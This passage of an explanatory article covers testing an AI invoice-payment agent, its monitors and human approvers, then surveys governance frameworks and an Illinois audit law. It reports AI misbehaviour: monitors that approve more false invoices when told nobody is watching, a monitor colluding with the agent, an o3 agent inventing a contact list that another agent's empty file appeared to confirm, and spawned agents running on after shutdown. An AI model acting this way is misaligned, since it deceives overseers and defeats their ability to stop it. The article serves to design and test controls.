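Reid and colleagues describe a related test that changes only what the model is told about its situation, such as that it is being evaluated or that nobody is monitoring it. If the monitor approves more false invoices when it is told nobody is watching, the company should reject that monitor.

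### Proving that records are out of reach

The company also needs proof that the agent cannot alter the log or the receipts. It could use a method from one of IMDA's case studies, in which Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested a property developer's system using seven user accounts and four kinds of business data. Knovel logged into restricted accounts, asked indirect questions about data those accounts should not be able to access, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

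The invoice company can make a similar grid of every role's account against every record. For each pair, the tester tries to read, change and delete the record directly, then tries to get another role to do it. The second attempt checks for what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its permissions at someone else's request. The test should fail if, for example, the agent can persuade a help-desk agent to correct a receipt.

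Files the agent is allowed to create can also cause trouble if others mistake them for evidence. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

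Mixing models from different developers did not prevent this error, because all the agents relied on the same file. The invoice company should therefore use the agent's account to save a false receipt in every folder the agent can write to, and confirm that the payment program ignores it.

### Testing the people and the stop button

Human approvers need testing too. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, because very few rejections or very fast responses may mean that they approve without reading. A low rejection rate may also mean that few invoices are false, so planted invoices give better evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload and when they have enough time. If an approver finds 18 of 20 planted invoices when unhurried but 12 of 20 on an ordinary day, the company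 should reduce the workload before it considers replacing the approver.

The company should decide before launch what will make it stop the agent or a monitor.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A monitor refuses an invoice | Hold that payment |
| An investigator confirms that the invoice is false | Pause the agent until a person has checked its other pending proposals |
| The records expose four or more false invoices in a month that both monitors had approved | Suspend the monitors involved and have people approve urgent payments |
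| The agent tries to change a log, receipt or supplier file | Revoke its credentials immediately |
| The human approver is absent or behind | Leave the affected payments waiting |

The threshold of four comes from the earlier assumptions. The records expose about 18 false invoices a month, and honest monitors would both have approved 3.25% of those, or about 0.6. If errors on different invoices are independent, four or more such joint approvals in a month would occur by chance about once in 35 years. A fraudster who sent several copies of one good forgery could also trigger this rule, so the suspension should lead to an investigation and not be treated as proof of collusion. The comparison works only if the monitors record their verdicts on every invoice, including those the receipt check has already stopped.

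The company also has to test its procedure for stopping an agent. An agent may have started other agents, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running after the first one stops. The company should halt the agent in the middle of a test batch, then check that the agents it started have also stopped, its credentials no longer work and no queued payment leaves the bank.

The company should repeat the joint-miss and author tests after every change to a monitor's model or instructions, because one added sentence in the instructions could make a monitor skip a check. This is stricter than IMDA's suggestion of a lighter review for minor changes such as refinements to a prompt.

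### What frameworks and laws ask for

The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026 offers a range of controls for multi-agent systems and lets each organisation choose among them. It extends separation of duties to AI agents. It also recommends checking which agents share a base model and considering different base models, especially where one language model evaluates another's work.

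The framework discusses collusion mainly among agents from different organisations. For example, it cites German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing algorithms. An agent and a monitor inside one company fall under the chapter on single organisations, which covers shared errors and agents that conform to each other. A company that read only that chapter would find many of the right controls but little about a monitor that knowingly approves a bad payment.

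Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated in May 2026, also names collusion, again using pricing agents from different companies as its example. It recommends structured messages, limits on shared memory, agents that monitor other agents and logs that nobody can delete. It doesn't recommend rotating the monitors. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

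Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory for large developers of the most advanced models under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no such audit. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

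From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise. Neither requirement by itself limits how long one auditor can serve the same developer. The audit concerns the developer's compliance, so a clean report would not show the invoice company whether two of that developer's models would approve each other's false payments.

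AI companies also pledged in September 2026 to accept outside evaluators and auditors. The Gujarat pollution trial suggests that their customers should ask who chooses and pays the evaluator, whether anyone repeats a random sample of the tests, and how long an evaluator can stay.
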